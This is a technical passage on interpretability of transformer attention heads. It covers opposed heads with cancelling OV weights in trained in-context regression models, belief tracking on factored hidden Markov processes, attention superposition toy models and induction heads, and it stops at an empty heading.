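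The same flat direction affects training. The slope of the loss along an exchange between two heads contains the factor $A^1 - A^2$, so if the patterns hardly differ on the training data, the loss barely changes from one split to another. The split then depends heavily on the starting weights and on chance. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, only partly determines the split. Splitting a head into shares of $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ means scaling its value and output weights by $\sqrt{\alpha}$ in one copy and $\sqrt{1-\alpha}$ in the other, and the squares add up to the original size for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The split into $3W$ and $-2W$ has five times the penalty. If two trained heads have nearly the same pattern, their shares are therefore close to arbitrary, but strongly opposed OV matrices would be surprising and a reason to look for inputs on which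 the patterns differ.

### Determined by the function, meaningful to a person

Tran and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 shows that no head's contribution duplicates a combination of the others on all inputs. Their summary is roughly that every head "plays its own unique role", but the theorem does not show that a head has the kind of role a person would describe, such as copying names or closing brackets.

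The fact that a layer's function determines a head's OV matrix is no evidence that the matrix is meaningful. A layer with random weights meets the theorem's conditions with probability one, so its function determines every head's OV matrix before any training, even though those matrices are noise. A trained head may likewise do several unrelated jobs, or only part of one, even if the function determines its OV matrix.

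The layer's function determines the summed matrix without any condition on the QK matrices, since sequences of identical tokens are enough to find it. The function determines the individual heads less securely. Yet in the two-head example the summed matrix is zero, so it contains nothing about the comparison that the layer makes.

Sometimes a property belongs to a few heads together. Shahverdi and colleagues trained a small network with one attention layer of eight heads to reproduce images, and encouraged it to treat an image and its mirror image alike. When they mirrored an input, most heads mirrored their attention patterns. For two heads, each one's pattern on the mirrored image was roughly the mirror of the other's pattern on the original, so the pair treats left and right alike even though neither head does so alone.

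## A trained regression model whose value-output weights sum to zero

The two-head layer with OV matrices $I$ and $-I$ was invented, but training can produce much the same arrangement. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes single attention layers trained to do linear regression. Whenever a layer had two or more heads, the OV weights behind its prediction summed to roughly zero, but the layer still predicted well. After training, each head reduces to two numbers, so one can check by hand what the per-head and summed accounts each get right.

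### The task and the model

In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the input, without any change to the weights. Here the task is to find a linear rule. For every sequence, He and colleagues draw a hidden vector $\beta$ of $d = 5$ numbers and $L = 40$ examples. Each example has an input $x_\ell$ of five independent, normally distributed numbers and an answer

$$y_\ell = \beta \cdot x_\ell + \text{noise}$$

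where the noise has variance $\sigma^2 = 0.1$. A new input $x_q$, the query, follows the examples, and the model has to predict its answer. Since $\beta$ changes with every sequence, the model can't store it and must estimate it from the 40 examples.

Each example is one token containing the six numbers $(x_\ell, y_\ell)$, and the query is the token $(x_q, 0)$. The model is a softmax attention layer that adds its output to the residual stream, and its prediction is the last entry at the query's position. That entry starts at zero, so the prediction comes entirely from the heads. The mask also stops tokens from attending to themselves, so the query can attend only to the 40 examples. He and colleagues trained the model from PyTorch's default random weights, using the Adam optimizer to minimize squared error for 500,000 steps of 256 sequences each.

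This setting is much simpler than a language model. The data are synthetic, and the model has only one layer, with no normalization or position vectors. The heads have full 6 × 6 weight matrices, so their OV matrices need not have low rank.

### Two numbers per head

Most of the weights cannot affect the prediction. The prediction is a single entry of the output, so only the OV weights that write to that entry matter, and the zero in the query token cancels part of the QK matrix. Among the weights that do matter, He and colleagues found the same form in every trained head. The QK matrix multiplies the five input numbers by a single scale $\omega_h$, so the score for example $\ell$ is $\omega_h\, x_\ell \cdot x_q$. The OV matrix ignores the inputs and multiplies the answer by a single number $\mu_h$. The prediction is therefore

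$$\hat y_q = \sum_h \mu_h \sum_\ell a_\ell^h\, y_\ell, \qquad a_\ell^h = \frac{e^{\omega_h x_\ell \cdot x_q}}{\sum_j e^{\omega_h x_j \cdot x_q}}$$

Each head takes a weighted average of the 40 answers and multiplies it by $\mu_h$. The head gives more weight to examples whose inputs point in the same direction as the query if $\omega_h$ is positive, and to examples whose inputs point the other way if it is negative. In every head that contributes to the prediction, $\omega_h$ and $\mu_h$ have the same sign.

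| Layer | QK scale $\omega$ | OV scale $\mu$ | Sum of $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.52 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Two heads | 0.13 and −0.13 | 3.5 and −3.5 | about 0 |
| Four heads | 0.13 (head 2), −0.13 (heads 1 and 3), about 0 (head 4) | 3.5 (head 2), −3.5 together (heads 1 and 3), about 0 (head 4) | about 0 |

With a second head, the QK scale falls to a quarter of its single-head size and the OV scale more than doubles. This suggests that the two heads together use a different method rather than a refinement of the single-head solution.

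### How two opposed heads take a gradient step

To see what the method is, write $s_\ell = x_\ell \cdot x_q$ for the similarity between example $\ell$ and the query, $\bar s$ for its average over the examples, and $\bar y$ for the average answer. For a small $\omega$, $e^{\omega s_\ell}$ is about $1 + \omega s_\ell$, and the softmax denominator is about $L(1 + \omega \bar s)$. Dividing one by the other and dropping terms in $\omega^2$ gives

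$$a_\ell \approx \frac{1}{L}\big[1 + \omega\,(s_\ell - \bar s)\big]$$

The head attends almost evenly, with a slight tilt towards similar examples. Let the positive head have the scales $\omega$ and $\mu$, and the negative head $-\omega$ and $-\mu$. They write

$$\mu \bar y + \frac{\mu\omega}{L}\sum_\ell (s_\ell - \bar s)\,y_\ell \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\mu \bar y + \frac{\mu\omega}{L}\sum_\ell (s_\ell - \bar s)\,y_\ell$$

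The average answer cancels. The second terms are equal because the negative head reverses both the tilt and the sign of what it writes. With $\bar x$ as the average input, the layer's prediction is

$$\hat y_q \approx \Big[\frac{2\mu\omega}{L}\sum_\ell y_\ell\,(x_\ell - \bar x)\Big]\cdot x_q$$

The expression in brackets is an estimate of $\beta$, and gradient descent gives the same one. Start with the estimate $b = 0$ and measure its error on the examples by

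$$\frac{1}{2L}\sum_\ell \big(b\cdot(x_\ell - \bar x) - y_\ell\big)^2$$

The gradient at $b = 0$ is $-\frac{1}{L}\sum_\ell y_\ell (x_\ell - \bar x)$. One step of size $\eta = 2\mu\omega$ in the opposite direction gives the bracketed estimate. He and colleagues call this debiased gradient descent because it subtracts the average input first.

The step size is 2 × 3.5 × 0.13 = 0.91 with the rounded weights and 0.887 with the unrounded ones. According to the theory of He and colleagues, the best step size is $1/(1 + (1+\sigma^2)d/L)$, which is 0.879 here. The approximation is more accurate than most first-order formulas because reversing the sign of $\omega$ in both heads exactly reverses the pair's output. The $\omega^2$ terms therefore cancel, and the error begins with $\omega^3$.

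A small case with one-dimensional inputs shows the cancellation. Suppose there are two examples with inputs 1.5 and −0.5, the answers equal the inputs, and the query is 1, so the correct answer is 1. The positive head attends to the examples with weights 0.565 and 0.435, averages the answers to 0.629, and outputs 2.20. The negative head swaps the weights, averages the answers to 0.371, and outputs −1.30. The prediction is the sum, about 0.90. Each head's output includes the average answer, 0.5, multiplied by that head's OV scale. This product is 1.75 for the positive head and −1.75 for the negative head, so the two cancel in the sum. The rest of each head's output is about 0.45.

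The negative head subtracts the answers of examples that point away from the query. For a linear rule, this provides the same kind of evidence as adding the answers of examples that point towards it, so the head is not suppressing what the positive head promotes, even though its OV weight is negative. Neither head is useful alone in this form. Deleting the negative head leaves half the gradient step plus 3.5 times the average answer.

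### What the summed view predicts

Now suppose that both heads had the same attention pattern, with weights $a_\ell$. The prediction would be

$$\hat y_q = (\mu_1 + \mu_2)\sum_\ell a_\ell\, y_\ell$$

When both heads share one attention pattern, the layer's prediction is the sum of the OV weights times a weighted average of the answers. The OV weights are about 3.5 and −3.5, so that prediction is about zero for any shared pattern, including the average of the two real ones. Under the summed account, this layer does nothing. Always predicting zero ignores the examples and gives a mean squared error of 1.1, the variance of the answers. The layer's entire prediction is in the remainder, which the summed account leaves out.

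The two heads' attention patterns are fairly similar. For a typical query, moving about a fifth of one head's attention would turn its pattern into the other's. But the layer makes its prediction by multiplying the difference between the patterns by a large difference in OV weights, 7 in this case. An analyst who looked at the attention maps might well describe both heads as attending broadly to all examples and wrongly decide that it was safe to add their OV weights.

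In He and colleagues' approximation of the loss, the best two-head layer is a limit in which $\omega$ shrinks to zero and $\mu$ grows without bound while their product stays fixed. Both patterns then approach the same uniform average, yet the layer still takes the full gradient step. Any test for whether heads form a pattern group therefore has to measure how much their OV weights differ as well as how similar their patterns are.

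The values 0.13 and 3.5 lie on the way to that limit. In the training runs, the QK scales first rose and then fell, while the OV scales kept growing. Near the end, the loss hardly changes along this path, so the final values depend on the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps. The step size $2\mu\omega$ is a more stable description of the layer than either number alone.

### Why training drives the sum to zero

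The loss approximation also explains why the OV weights cancel. He and colleagues derive it for layers that already have the two-numbers-per-head form, many examples and small QK scales. One can write it as

$$\sigma^2 + \Big(1 - \sum_h \mu_h\omega_h\Big)^2 + \frac{1+\sigma^2}{L}\Big[\Big(\sum_h \mu_h\Big)^2 + d\Big(\sum_h \mu_h\omega_h\Big)^2 + \frac{d^2}{2}\Big(\sum_h \mu_h\omega_h^2\Big)^2 + \dots\Big]$$

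The first squared term favors a gradient step of about the right size and pushes $\mu_h$ and $\omega_h$ towards the same sign. The first term in the square brackets directly penalizes the sum of the OV weights. The layer multiplies this sum by the average answer and adds the result to its prediction. Because the inputs vary around zero, the average of 40 answers does not help predict the query's answer and only adds noise.

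This fits the earlier result that the summed matrix describes what a layer does with what the visible tokens have in common. The common part is useless in this task, so training removes it and keeps the differences between examples, which are useful. The heads also end up with QK scales of equal size because the next term in the brackets, which contains $\omega_h^2$, vanishes too if the $\mu_h$ sum to zero and all the $\omega_h^2$ are equal.

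A single head cannot cancel its own OV weight without also removing its prediction. Limiting the noise requires a small $\mu$, and getting a large enough response from a small $\mu$ requires a large $\omega$. The higher-order terms then grow, and the head is no longer close to gradient descent. The theoretical optimum for this tradeoff is $\omega = 1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$, not far from the trained value of 0.52.

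He and colleagues tested how much of this depends on the exponential in the softmax and on the inputs being uncorrelated. When they replaced the exponential with other functions, such as $1 + \tanh(x)$ and $(1+x)^2$, the QK scales ranged from 0.15 to 0.37 and the OV scales from 1.7 to 3.3, but the two heads still had opposite weights, and the step size stayed between 0.88 and 1.01. When they made the five input numbers correlated, the QK matrices were close to multiples of the inverse covariance matrix instead of the identity, with opposite signs in the two heads, and the OV weights again added up to zero.

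The assumption that the task is symmetric is harder to drop. In linear regression with inputs centered on zero, an example $(x, y)$ is exactly as likely as $(-x, -y)$, so attending to dissimilar examples and subtracting their answers works as well as attending to similar examples and adding theirs. Text generally lacks this symmetry, so there is no reason to expect exact cancellation in a language model. The explanation is also incomplete for the regression model. He and colleagues observed randomly initialized matrices settling into the two-number form in experiments, but their analysis assumes this form.

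### Four heads and the errors by number of heads

With four heads, head 2 is positive and heads 1 and 3 are negative. The negative heads have almost the same QK scale, and therefore almost the same attention pattern on every sequence. Together they write

$$(\mu_1 + \mu_3)\sum_\ell a_\ell\, y_\ell$$

with $\mu_1 + \mu_3 \approx -3.5$. Only this total affects the prediction. OV weights of −1 and −2.5 would do the same as −1.75 and −1.75, which is the freedom that the uniqueness theorems allow for heads with equal QK matrices. Adding the OV weights of heads 1 and 3 is therefore correct and removes an arbitrary detail. If one also adds the weight of head 2, which has a different pattern, the total is zero and the prediction is lost.

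Head 4 is idle, with its QK scale and OV weight both near zero. If only the QK scale were zero, the head would still attend evenly and write $\mu_4$ times the average answer. He and colleagues also saw idle heads in some three-head runs, depending on the random seed.

When the heads are grouped by pattern, the four-head layer has the same QK scales as the two-head layer and the same totals of 3.5 and −3.5. The three-head layers also converged to these values. The test errors, which He and colleagues measured on sequences of different lengths after training on 40 examples, are consistent with this. All layers with two or more heads had practically the same error as a gradient descent step, and the single-head layer did worse. The error fell as the number of examples grew, even beyond 40. A version without softmax, which has to divide by a fixed number of examples, got worse on sequences longer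 than those in training.

He et al. plot these errors as curves, but the sizes can be estimated from their formulas. At 40 examples, the loss approximation gives about 0.37 for the best single head and 0.22 for the best pair. The single-head figure is rough because that head's QK scale is large. Their exact formula gives 0.24 for one ordinary gradient step without subtracting the average input. All these errors include 0.1 from noise that no method can predict.

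They describe the multi-head layers as nearly optimal "up to a proportional factor", but that factor is not small here. Their bound on the ratio of the layer's error to the lowest achievable error, derived for very long sequences, is about 2.1 with these settings. The layer takes one good gradient step, while the best method, a form of ridge regression, solves the whole problem.

*Superiority of Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Linear Regression* (2024), an earlier paper by Cui and colleagues, supports the comparison between one head and several by proving that two heads can have a lower loss than the best single head when there are many examples. The paper describes a family of two-head layers in which one setting matches the best single-head loss. It shows that this setting is a local maximum, so moving away from it reduces the loss. Cui and colleagues also observed QK scales of opposite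 sign in two-head layers and no further gain from adding heads.

### Three heads for two tasks

Grouping heads by pattern has so far given a complete and simple description, but it works less neatly for a variant with two tasks. In this variant, He and colleagues gave every example six input numbers and two answers. The first answer depends on inputs 1 to 4 and the second on inputs 3 to 6, so the tasks share inputs 3 and 4. Each head now has six QK scales, one per input, and two OV scales, one per answer.

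The result depends on the number of heads:

- One head serves both tasks with a single pattern. Its QK scales are about 0.5 for the shared inputs and 0.42 for the others.
- Two heads form an opposed pair that also serves both tasks, with QK scales of about 0.13 for the shared inputs and 0.12 for the others. Each answer's prediction therefore uses two inputs that are irrelevant to it.
- Four heads form two opposed pairs. Each pair uses only the four inputs of its own task and writes only to that task's answer.

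Three heads are too few to form a separate pair for each task, but the layer still approximates two separate gradient steps, each with the correct inputs. All three heads contribute to both answers. One head's value-output weight is negative for both tasks, another's is positive for both, and the third's is negative for the first task and positive for the second.

The first-order derivation applies to each input separately. For small QK scales, an input's influence on an answer depends on each head's QK scale for that input times its OV scale for that answer, summed over heads. The following round numbers have the same structure as the trained values, but in a real layer the QK scales would be much smaller and the OV scales correspondingly larger.

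| | QK, inputs 1–2 | QK, inputs 3–4 | QK, inputs 5–6 | OV, answer 1 | OV, answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Head 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Head 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

For answer 1, the products add up to 3 for inputs 1–2, 3 for inputs 3–4, and 0 for inputs 5–6. For answer 2, they add up to 0, 3 and 3. Each answer depends equally on its four relevant inputs and not at all on the other two. Head 1 lets inputs 5–6 influence answer 1, but head 3 cancels that influence.

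Both OV columns sum to zero, so the summed view again predicts zero output for both tasks. Grouping heads by attention pattern doesn't simplify the layer either, because all three patterns differ. The per-head view gives the right output, but no head corresponds to a task, and a description of head 1 alone would include an effect that the layer does not have. The tasks appear only in the sum, across heads, of the products of QK and OV scales.

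In this kind of arrangement, which researchers call attention superposition, several heads share one function and one head serves several. Tasks can also share a layer without superposition. In earlier work by Chen and others, which He and colleagues discuss, the layer had as many heads as tasks and special starting weights, and each head learned one task. He and colleagues expect superposition whenever a layer has more than two heads but fewer than two per task. Their evidence is the case of three heads and two tasks, where the learned weights varied from run to run.

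## Small models trained on data with known hidden factors

The three regression heads kept two tasks separate, although no head was dedicated to either task. The same could happen in models trained, like language models, to predict the next token. If a text has several independent hidden sources, the model might use separate heads for each source, or use the same heads for several sources. Researchers cannot determine which happens from ordinary text because nobody knows its hidden sources, so they have generated sequences from sources they designed. They can then calculate what a perfect predictor would have to track and compare that with what a small transformer learns.

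### What an ideal predictor keeps track of

A hidden Markov model has a few internal states. At each step it moves at random between them and emits a token, and an observer sees only the tokens. Much of this research uses a model called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens. At each step, it moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$ and stays where it is with probability $1-2x$. It then emits the current state's preferred token with probability $\alpha$ and each of the other two tokens with probability $(1-\alpha)/2$.

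An optimal observer holds a probability for each state, together called a belief, and updates the belief by Bayes' rule after every token. Suppose $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. The belief starts at one third for each state, and after one token 0 it is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). If the observer then misses a token, the belief becomes (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). The first probability was 0.267 above one third and is now 0.147 above it, so the difference has shrunk by a factor of 0.55. This factor, $1-3x$, is the decay rate and an eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities. Evidence from a token $n$ steps back has faded by a factor of $(1-3x)^n$.

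A factored process runs several such models side by side and combines their outputs into a single token. If the models are independent, an ideal predictor can update its belief about each one separately, using only that model's part of the token. It can store the result in joint form, with one probability for every combination of states, or in factored form, with a separate belief for each factor. For $N$ three-state factors, the joint form takes $3^N - 1$ dimensions. The factored form takes $2N$ and loses no information when the factors are independent.

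### Separate subspaces for separate factors

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers use the joint or the factored form. They combined five factors, three of them Mess3 models and two of them generalized relatives of hidden Markov models with four outputs each. Each of the 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible combinations of outputs became a single numbered token, so no token showed its five parts. The joint form needs 242 dimensions and the factored form needs 10. Their main model had four layers and a residual stream of 120 dimensions. Models with 480 dimensions, enough to hold the joint form, gave similar results.

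Accounting for 95% of the variance in the activations took about 100 directions before training and 11 after. The factored form predicts 10 at that threshold, and the joint form predicts 135. Shai and colleagues then varied one factor at a time, with the other four fixed, to find the directions that change with it. The dimensions for the five factors added up to 14, while the five sets of activations pooled together needed 12. These numbers would be equal if the subspaces were orthogonal, and they are close, so the overlap is small. The token embeddings were already divided by factor, before any attention layer.

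When Shai and colleagues added noise by randomly replacing some of the tokens, beliefs about different factors became correlated, so representing each factor separately lost information. The models' representations still collapsed to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps, though at high noise levels they later expanded into more. The preprint calls this an inductive bias, a preference built into the architecture. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Transformers learn factored representations* mentions only the gradual expansion, which is the safer description.

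Finding a belief in the activations does not prove that the model uses it. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) provides causal evidence of such use in the related case of processes that influence each other. Its experiments replaced the belief about one process with a counterfactual one and showed that the beliefs could be steered individually.

### Why decay rates matter to attention

Bayes' rule works step by step, since each new belief depends on the last. An attention layer instead handles all positions at once, and with patterns that ignore what the tokens are, it can only add up contributions from single tokens. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, derived the belief that such a sum can represent. For Mess3 it is

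$$b_i = \pi + \sum_{j \le i} (1-3x)^{\,i-j}\,\delta(z_j)$$

where $\pi$ is the starting belief and $\delta(z_j)$ is the shift that token $z_j$ causes on its own, such as (0.267, −0.133, −0.133) for token 0. With the earlier settings, two 0s in a row give the first state a probability of 0.747 by this formula and 0.735 by Bayes' rule. A third 0 widens the gap, to 0.827 against 0.788. The feed-forward layer that follows attention has to correct the difference.

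Each term in the sum has the form of an attention head's output. An attention pattern can supply the decay, which depends only on the distance between two positions, and an OV matrix can supply the shift, which depends only on the token. Piotrowski and colleagues found both the decay and the shift in trained one-layer transformers. The attention weights hardly depended on the tokens and decayed with distance at the predicted rate, while the OV matrix sent the three tokens towards the corners of a triangle. The match was close for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6 and weaker outside that range.

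If $x$ is above one third, the decay rate is negative, so a token's effect changes sign at every step. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head cannot reproduce this alternation, and single-head models predicted worse. When the model had two heads, one attended to tokens an even number of steps back and the other to tokens an odd number back, and their OV matrices wrote in opposite directions. As with the opposed regression heads, adding the OV matrices would cancel much of what the layer does.

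### A prediction for two factors

A head has only one attention pattern, but its OV matrix can write into several subspaces at once. Two factors with the same decay rate can therefore share a head. Simplex, the research group that ran these Mess3 studies, preregistered a prediction based on this for transformers trained on pairs of independent Mess3 factors.

| Decay rates | Heads predicted | Division of the work |
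|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 1 | both factors share one pattern |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 2 | one head for each factor |
| 0.7 and −0.3 | 3 | one head for the first factor, two for the second |
| 0.7 and −0.7 | 2 | one head for even distances, one for odd, both serving both factors |

No results from these four experiments appear to have been published, so the prediction is neither confirmed nor refuted. One of the experiments cannot be run as described, because the decay rate of a Mess3 factor can't be below −0.5. The probability of staying, $1-2x$, can't be negative, so $x$ is at most one half. A pair of decay rates such as 0.4 and −0.4 would test the same idea.

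The case of 0.7 and −0.3 has a different problem, because two heads would be enough in principle. Let one head's weights at distance $n$ be proportional to $0.7^n + (-0.3)^n$ and the other's to $0.7^n - (-0.3)^n$:

| | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.316 |
| Head 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.370 |
| Half the sum | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.343 |
| Half of head 1 minus head 2 | −0.30 | 0.09 | −0.027 |

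All the weights are positive, so they can be turned into attention patterns by scaling both rows by 0.35 and leaving the remaining weight on the current token, whose contribution the embedding can adjust. The OV matrices then add the two heads for the first factor and subtract one from the other for the second. This is the even-and-odd arrangement from the last row of Simplex's prediction, adapted to unequal rates. The task does not require three heads, so if training did produce three here, the cause would be something about training.

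The two heads in this layer write the first factor with the same sign and the second with opposite signs. The second factor therefore cancels in the summed OV matrix, which contains only the first.

The case of 0.7 and 0.3 needs two patterns, because neither sequence of weights is a multiple of the other. But the heads don't have to handle one factor each. One head could use $0.7^n$ and the other the average of $0.7^n$ and $0.3^n$. Twice the second pattern minus the first gives $0.3^n$, so the first head contributes to both factors.

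### What a factor requires of the heads

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, presented at ICML 2026, reports that trained transformers use this freedom. The study trained models on factored processes and asked whether factors in orthogonal subspaces also have separate attention circuits. They need not, because each factor's update constrains only the total that all the heads together route into its subspace. For factors like Mess3, one can write the constraint as

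$$\sum_h a_{ij}^h\, x_j W^h P_k = \lambda_k^{\,i-j}\,\delta_k(x_j)$$

Here $a_{ij}^h$ is the weight that head $h$ at position $i$ gives to an earlier token $j$, $P_k$ projects onto the subspace of factor $k$, $\lambda_k$ is the factor's decay rate, and $\delta_k(x_j)$ is the shift that token $j$ should cause in that subspace. The equation constrains the sum over heads but not the individual terms.

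In the trained models, some heads specialized in one factor, some combined with others to implement one factor, and some contributed to several. This division of work depended on the decay rates, as Simplex had expected, but also on the number of heads and the course of training.

This freedom is consistent with the uniqueness theorems, which apply to layers that agree on all possible inputs. Here the layers only have to agree on the embeddings and positions that occur in the data.

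To recover the total when the individual attention maps are hard to read, the study introduces effective subspace attention. Its abstract defines the measure in words, as a scalar that combines attention patterns with OV routing. In the present notation, a quantity that fits this description is

$$e_{ij}^k = \sum_h a_{ij}^h\, c_{jk}^h$$

where $c_{jk}^h$ is the signed length of $x_j W^h P_k$ along the direction of $\delta_k(x_j)$. It is negative when the head pushes the belief the wrong way. In the example with decay rates of 0.7 and −0.3, neither head's pattern decays at either rate. But $e^k$ is proportional to half the sum of the two rows for the first factor and to half their difference for the second, so it shows the correct decay for both.

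This measure pairs each head's OV matrix with that head's attention pattern, sums the results across heads, and then separates the sum by subspace, so it fits neither the per-head view nor the summed view. Unlike either view, it requires the analyst to know the subspaces.

### Toy models of attention superposition

Heads that share functions in this way fit an idea that Jermyn, Olah and Henighan had proposed in a short research note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. They trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain patterns of the form "A … B, then C" were unusually common. The patterns conflicted like "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", where the right continuation depends on the attending word ("in" or "at"). When there were more conflicting patterns than heads, the models spread the patterns over the heads. In the note's example, at least two heads encoded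 each pattern.

A made-up example with two heads and three continuations shows how this can work. Suppose head 1, when it attends to "keep", adds 3 to the score of "mind", −3 to "bay" and 1 to "wraps". Head 2 adds −3, 3 and 1 to the same three scores, respectively. Attention to any other token adds nothing.

| Attending word | Heads that attend to "keep" | "mind" | "bay" | "wraps" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
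| "in" | head 1 | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| "at" | head 2 | −3 | 3 | 1 |
| "under" | both | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The correct word wins by 2 every time, though no head is responsible for "keep under wraps". An analyst who studied only head 1 would see mainly a "mind" head with an unexplained weak effect on "wraps". The summed OV matrix is just as misleading, because it gives the last row for every attending word and so links "keep" only to "wraps". Jermyn, Olah and Henighan concluded that one should be cautious about studying a single head in isolation.

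Jermyn, Olah and Conerly describe a later, better-known example in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), with five attention functions in two heads. They generated five "true" heads with random, fixed OV matrices and gave each a new random attention pattern for every sample. The target was the heads' summed output, with negative values set to zero. The model received the five patterns and learned a single matrix that mixed both the patterns and the OV matrices from five into two.

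Let $m_k$ be the pair of numbers that says how much of function $k$ goes into each head. Multiplying out gives the output before negative values are removed:

$$\sum_k \sum_l (m_k \cdot m_l)\, A^k X W^l$$

The terms with $k = l$ are the five functions. The others are interference, and each pairs one function's pattern with another function's OV matrix. Some interference is unavoidable because five vectors in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other. If the vectors were equally long and evenly spaced, each function would interfere with two others at 31% of full strength and with the remaining two at −81%. This is tolerable only if most of the mismatched products are close to zero, which explains why superposition depended on sparse OV matrices. The researchers tended not to see it with dense ones. The trained vectors formed a regular arrangement, similar to those found in earlier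 work on how networks store more features than they have neurons.

This setup leaves out much of attention, since the model receives its patterns ready-made and has no queries, keys or softmax. If the five vectors point in all directions of the plane, some of the mixing numbers are negative, and the mixed patterns can then contain negative weights, which no real head could produce. The example shows that five pattern-and-matrix pairs can be compressed into two, but it doesn't show whether a trained softmax layer would learn such a compression. The 2023 models are better evidence on that question.

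*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* covers a case in which the attending token stays the same, but what the model has to copy from one token depends on another token that the head is not attending to. A one-layer model with two heads solved the task with perfect accuracy by using interference between heads that attended to different tokens. *Gated Attention Blocks* returned to the conflicting patterns of 2023 to try to remove the superposition.

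These toy models have influenced work on language models. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, gives the five-function example as one reason Anthropic made attention superposition a priority. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) states the hypothesis for language models in general. It also raises the question, which the toy models don't answer, of why some functions are spread across heads while others, such as continuing a sequence that has occurred before, are mostly carried out by a single induction head.

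### How far the results carry over to language models

When the hidden factors are known, researchers can distinguish explanations that look the same in a language model. A head that seems uninterpretable may do several jobs, do part of a job that it shares with other heads, or be the wrong unit to study. If the data come from a factored process, researchers can calculate the required total and check whether the heads add up to it. One trained model in which factors share heads is also enough to refute the claim that a model with separate representations of the factors must compute them in separate heads, but it doesn't show how often such sharing occurs in language models.

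Even when the ideal predictor is known, a model may compute something different. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) examined 45 small transformers that had to infer a hidden cause from its effects. The ideal belief took five values, but after attention the models distinguished only three cases, regardless of how strong the evidence was: evidence for one value of the cause, evidence for the other, and a tie.

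The processes are also unusually well suited to attention. In Mess3 every token is evidence, and its weight depends only on its distance, whereas a head that links "in" to "keep" has to choose tokens by their content. A sum of single-token contributions cannot compute whether two random bits differ, because neither bit alone carries any information about the answer. Piotrowski and colleagues add that the details of their correspondence no longer hold when the first layer has many heads, and GPT-2 small has twelve per layer. The biggest obstacle is that nobody has a list of the hidden factors behind ordinary text, so an analyst would have to find the subspaces before applying effective subspace attention.

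Still, one comparison between language models fits this picture. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* measured how similar attention heads are across training runs with different random starting weights. Heads in the middle layers varied the most, while the residual stream was comparatively stable. We would expect this if the data largely determine what the stream must contain but not how the heads divide the work. Other explanations are possible, since a layer can also reach similar results by different computations. Weight decay made the heads substantially more stable, which suggests that some of the variation occurs because the prediction task doesn't fully determine what each head does. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* offers more direct evidence that heads share work, since the attention components it extracts from a language model typically span several heads.

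## Circuit studies that treat single heads as the units of explanation

Heads that share work are hard to interpret individually, but language models also contain heads with jobs simple enough to state in a sentence. Researchers find these heads by comparing where a head attends with what its OV matrix writes, then removing the head to see what changes. This work usually produces a circuit, a small set of components that together carry out one behavior. The best-understood circuits strongly support the per-head view because their explanations depend on which attention pattern is paired with which OV matrix.

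### Induction heads

If a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and the word "Aunt" comes up again, "Sally" is a good guess for the next word. An induction head makes this kind of prediction for arbitrary pairs of tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by two properties, tested on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and it raises that token's score (copying).

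Induction takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token, so the position of "Sally" also contains the information that "Aunt" came before. At the second "Aunt", the QK matrix of the later head, called the induction head, matches the current word with that information. The induction head therefore attends to "Sally", and its OV matrix copies "Sally" into the prediction.

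Elhage and colleagues proposed a test for copying that needs only the weights. Let $W_E$ be the embedding matrix, with one row per token in the vocabulary, and let $W_U$ be the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Leaving normalization aside, each row of

$$W_E\,W^h\,W_U$$

lists what head $h$ adds to all the scores when it attends only to that row's token. If an eigenvalue of this matrix is positive, some combination of tokens raises the scores of the same combination. The matrix has about 2.5 billion entries in GPT-2 small, but its nonzero eigenvalues are those of the 64 × 64 matrix $W_O^h W_U W_E W_V^h$, so the test is cheap.

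One can summarize the result by dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. A head with only positive eigenvalues gets 1, and random weights give about 0. In a one-layer model, 10 of 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues. The test is good evidence of copying but not proof. For example, the matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{bmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but attending to the first token lowers that token's own score. The test also has to use one head at a time, since the eigenvalues of a sum can suggest copying that no head does.

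An induction head copies the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. Copying alone doesn't make a head an induction head, as the one-layer result shows, and only the attention pattern determines which token the head copies. The sum of several copying heads' OV matrices still copies, but it no longer shows which head copies from where.

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behavior because eigenvalue analysis is much harder in large models with feed-forward layers. They studied 34 models and ablated single heads more than 50,000 times. They found strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most of the improvement in prediction as the context gets longer in small attention-only models, but they describe the evidence for large models as correlational.

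### The indirect-object circuit

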